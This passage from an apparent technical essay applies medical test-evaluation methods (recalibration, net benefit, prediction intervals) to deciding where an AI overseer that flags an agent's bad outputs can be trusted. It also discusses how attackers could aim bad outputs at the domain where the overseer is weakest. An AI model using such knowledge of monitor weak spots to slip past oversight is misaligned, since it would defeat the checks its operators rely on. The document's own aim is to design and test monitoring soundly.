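The method requires researchers to repeat every step that used the data, whereas the leave-one-domain-out check described earlier refits only the pooled analysis. If developers wrote an evaluator's prompt after reading its errors in all eight domains, none of those domains can serve as a fresh test. They would have to write eight prompts, each based on a different set of seven domains, and test each prompt on the domain left out. This is a lot of work for prompts written by hand but easy for a threshold that software sets automatically.

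Riley, Ahmed and colleagues used the method to check forecasts from the ear thermometer. For each study, they predicted the number of fevers from that study's test results and the pooled accuracy in the other ten studies. The ratio of observed to expected fevers averaged 1.02, with a prediction interval from 0.78 to 1.31. A forecast in a new population had a 0.67 probability of being within 10% of the truth.

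*Untapped potential of multicenter studies* points out that cross-validation cannot show how a model would perform in a type of hospital missing from the data. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* recommends cross-validation over a single external validation, but notes that the model's developers usually carry it out themselves. An independent team would be less likely to make choices that favour the model.

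### Adjusting a test to local conditions

Some differences between hospitals are easy to correct for. The share of positive results that are right depends on how common the disease is, so a hospital can calculate that share from the pooled sensitivity and specificity and its own disease rate. The same calculation works for an overseer. If it catches 89% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, about 27% of its flags are correct when 2% of outputs are bad, and about 66% when 10% are.

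Riley, Ahmed and colleagues tried this with a hormone test that predicts low calcium after thyroid surgery. For one study, they forecast 34 cases using the average disease rate from the other studies, and 19 using the study's own rate. Only 11 patients had the condition. The test had raised more false alarms in that study than in the others, which correcting for the disease rate could not fix.

Recalibration adjusts the model's probabilities to local data. A common version keeps the order in which the model ranks patients and fits two numbers:

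$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{local}}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{model}})$$

The value of $a$ raises or lowers all the predicted risks, while $b$ spreads them out or pulls them together. Even a simple adjustment made a breast cancer model much more consistent across the eight countries where it was tested. Its calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme, initially had a prediction interval from 0.41 to 1.58. Riley, Ensor and colleagues report that re-estimating only the baseline death rate in each country narrowed the interval to between 0.93 and 1.08. Most of the apparent inconsistency had come from differences in death rates that the model did not account for.

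Recalibrating an overseer that produces a score would usually mean choosing a separate threshold for each domain. This helps where the overseer flags outputs too readily or too rarely, but not where it cannot tell bad outputs from acceptable ones. It also requires labelled cases from each domain.

### Net benefit

None of these measures takes account of how much harm each kind of error does. Net benefit does this by subtracting false alarms from correct detections at an agreed exchange rate:

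$$\text{NB} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $p_t$ is the threshold probability, the risk at which a doctor would be undecided about treatment. At that risk, the expected benefit of treating a sick patient equals the expected harm of treating a healthy one, so $p_t$ determines how much worse it is to leave a disease untreated than to treat a patient unnecessarily. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which implies that an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. According to *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, one correct detection is worth 49 false alarms at a 2% threshold.

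*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* compares net benefit to net profit, with true positives as income and false positives as expenditure. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cases per 100 patients with no false alarms.

A test is useful only if its net benefit is higher than that of treating everyone and higher than zero, the net benefit of treating no one. Riley, Archer and colleagues found that a model predicting the return of breast cancer was no better than treating everyone at thresholds below 38%. Another of their models, for deaths after a heart attack, overestimated high risks but was still useful, because doctors would treat a patient with a predicted risk of 40% the same way if the true risk were 30%.

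Recalibration can also raise net benefit. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* tested a British risk model on Dutch patients with psychosis. The original model gave more net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one only at thresholds of 25% or more, while the recalibrated version did so from 17%.

### The chance that a test is useful in a new setting

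*Random-effects meta-analysis of the clinical utility of tests and prediction models* (Wynants, Riley and colleagues, 2018) combines net benefit with a random-effects model. The model treats sensitivity, specificity and the disease rate in each setting as linked. Software draws many plausible new settings from the fitted distribution and calculates the test's net benefit in each. The probability that the test will be useful in a new setting is the share of these simulated settings in which it has a higher net benefit than both treating everyone and treating no one.

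That probability depends heavily on the exchange rate and on the disease rate. In an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, Wynants and colleagues report that for the ear thermometer, the probability ranged from nearly 0 to over 0.9, depending on how they weighed false alarms against missed fevers. For a model of ovarian cancer risk, it was 1.00 in a setting where 15% of patients had cancer and 0.75 where 35% did.

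In *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models*, Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2025) used the method to compare two ways of deciding which patients with ovarian tumours to refer to a cancer centre. They assumed that doctors would accept up to ten referrals for each cancer found. The results below are for patients who had surgery.

| Model | Sensitivity (prediction interval) | Specificity (prediction interval) | Chance of being useful in a new centre |
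|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX | 93% (71 to 99) | 77% (46 to 92) | 96% |
| RMI | 61% (38 to 81) | 92% (75 to 98) | 15% |

ADNEX would almost certainly be useful in a new centre, even though its specificity there could be below 50%, because a needless referral does much less harm than a missed cancer. RMI's higher specificity did not make up for the cancers it missed, and referring everyone would usually have been better. When the analysis also included patients who did not have surgery, the chance of being useful in a new centre rose to 99% for ADNEX and 58% for RMI.

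Most of the studies in the comparison had a high risk of bias. Three of the paper's authors had helped to develop ADNEX, although independent colleagues assessed the studies linked to its developers. The one study with a low risk of bias, which covered 17 centres, gave similar results.

### Applying net benefit to an overseer

Suppose 2% of an AI agent's outputs are bad, the overseer has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one miss costs as much as 200 needless human reviews. A person reviews every flagged output and always judges it correctly. If $\pi$ is the share of bad outputs, $c$ the catch rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $w$ the cost of a needless review relative to a miss (here 1/200), the net benefit per output is

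$$\text{NB} = \pi c - (1-\pi) f w$$

At the pooled mean catch rate of 89% from the eight-domain example, the net benefit is 0.02 × 0.89 − 0.98 × 0.05 / 200 = 0.0176. In the eighth domain, where the catch rate is 55%, it is 0.0108. Reviewing everything by hand is equivalent to flagging every output, so $c$ and $f$ are both 1 and the net benefit is 0.0151. The overseer is therefore better than full human review at the pooled mean but worse in the eighth domain.

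Setting the two net benefits equal gives the catch rate at which the overseer becomes worth using alone:

$$c = 1 - \frac{(1-\pi)(1-f)\,w}{\pi} = 1 - \frac{0.98\times 0.95}{200\times 0.02} \approx 77\%$$

Under the distribution used to calculate the prediction interval, a new domain has about a 23% chance of falling below that rate. With $\tau^2$ set to either end of its confidence interval, the chance ranges from about 10% to 32%. Both the required rate and the chance of missing it depend heavily on the assumptions.

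| Share of outputs that are bad | Cost of a miss, in needless reviews | Catch rate required | Chance that a new domain falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 7% | under 1% |
| 1% | 200 | 53% | 7% |
| 2% | 200 | 77% | 23% |
| 5% | 200 | 91% | 57% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 95% | 78% |

A fixed requirement such as "at least 80% in every domain" is therefore hard to justify without knowing how common and how harmful bad outputs are. The false-alarm rate matters much less here, since doubling it to 10% would raise the required catch rate only from 77% to 78%.

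These requirements assume that the company has enough reviewers to review everything. If it doesn't, the alternative to the overseer in a weak domain may be no check at all, which has a net benefit of zero. The overseer would then be worth using even at 55%.

### Four ways to deploy

Suppose each of the eight tested domains produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them bad, and the measured catch rates are the true ones. The next table adds up the misses and needless reviews under each policy, counting each miss as 200 needless reviews.

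| Policy | Misses | Needless reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1,600 | 0 | 320,000 |
| Human review of everything | 0 | 78,400 | 78,400 |
| Overseer in all eight domains | 216 | 3,920 | 47,120 |
| Overseer in seven, human review in the eighth | 126 | 13,230 | 38,430 |

Deploying the overseer everywhere is much better than reviewing everything by hand, but keeping human review in the weak domain is better still. Human review there adds 9,310 needless reviews but prevents 90 misses, which are as bad as 18,000 needless reviews. The developer can be fairly confident about the other seven domains, because the strict simultaneous lower bound for even the weakest of them is 77.6%, just above the required rate.

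Deciding whether to use the overseer in an untested domain is harder. The predictive distribution gives an expected catch rate of about 83% there, which is above the 77% threshold, so a developer who cares only about average loss should use the overseer instead of reviewing everything. Restricting it to tested domains would be as bad on average as adding about 2,600 needless reviews per 10,000 outputs in the new domain. The restriction makes sense if a very low catch rate would be intolerable, because the overseer has about a 6% chance of missing more than half of the bad outputs. It also makes sense if something about the domain suggests that the overseer will do worse there, in which case the 83% estimate is too high.

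Testing the overseer locally first is often the best choice. People could review the first 5,000 outputs in the new domain while the overseer judges the same ones, which would give about 100 bad outputs for measuring its catch rate. On average, this is worse than using the overseer from the start by the equivalent of about 1,300 needless reviews. Knowing whether to keep the overseer afterwards saves the equivalent of about 1,700 needless reviews per 10,000 outputs, so the test makes up for the initial loss after about 8,000 more outputs.

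A catch rate measured on 100 bad outputs has a standard error of about 4 points. This is likely to lead to the wrong choice only when the true rate is close to 77%, where the two policies cost about the same, so the error does little harm. The main domains where a local test is not worth running are therefore those with few outputs, where people may as well review everything, and those where bad outputs are so rare that the test would find hardly any.

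### Where the medical analogy fails

Attackers may look for the domain where an overseer is weakest, whereas diseases do not seek out hospitals with poor tests. If half of all bad outputs came from the eighth domain and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven, the overall catch rate would fall from 86.5% to 73%. Relying on an average based on past traffic therefore offers little protection against attackers who can choose their domain. Human review in the weak domain helps more because it removes the easiest target.

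Hospitals are also more alike than an AI evaluator's domains. Two hospitals both use the ear thermometer to look for fever in children, while an overseer may check database commands in one domain and emails in another. Exchangeability is harder to defend for such different tasks, and there is less data to check it with. Riley, Ensor and colleagues had data from 364 general practices, whereas most tests of evaluators cover fewer than ten domains.

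Net benefit adds up harms, so 100 misses count as exactly 100 times as bad as one. That is reasonable for needless referrals, but one command from an AI agent could destroy a company's only copy of its data. For harms that severe, a developer may prefer to forbid the action or require human approval every time, regardless of the average harm.

The calculation assumes that human review is perfect, which is false in both fields. People who must read thousands of harmless outputs may become careless. If they caught 80% of bad outputs when reviewing everything but 95% when reviewing only flagged ones, the overseer would be worth using if its catch rate were above about 60%, instead of 77%.

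Errors in the reference verdict also distort the measured spread. *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018* includes an analysis of a rapid test for tuberculosis meningitis, which researchers usually compare with a laboratory culture. The culture detects only about 69% of cases. When the analysis treated the culture as perfect, the rapid test's predicted sensitivity in a new setting ranged from 28% to 95%. Allowing for the culture's errors narrowed the range to between 40% and 83%, because some of the apparent variation in the rapid test had come from the culture.

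Medical models can stay in use for decades. RMI dates from 1990, and several national guidelines still recommend it. A developer may replace the model behind an overseer within months, which makes the old test results obsolete. But the developer can run the new overseer on stored outputs from every domain before switching to it, whereas a hospital needs new patients to test a new model if its records lack the necessary measurements.
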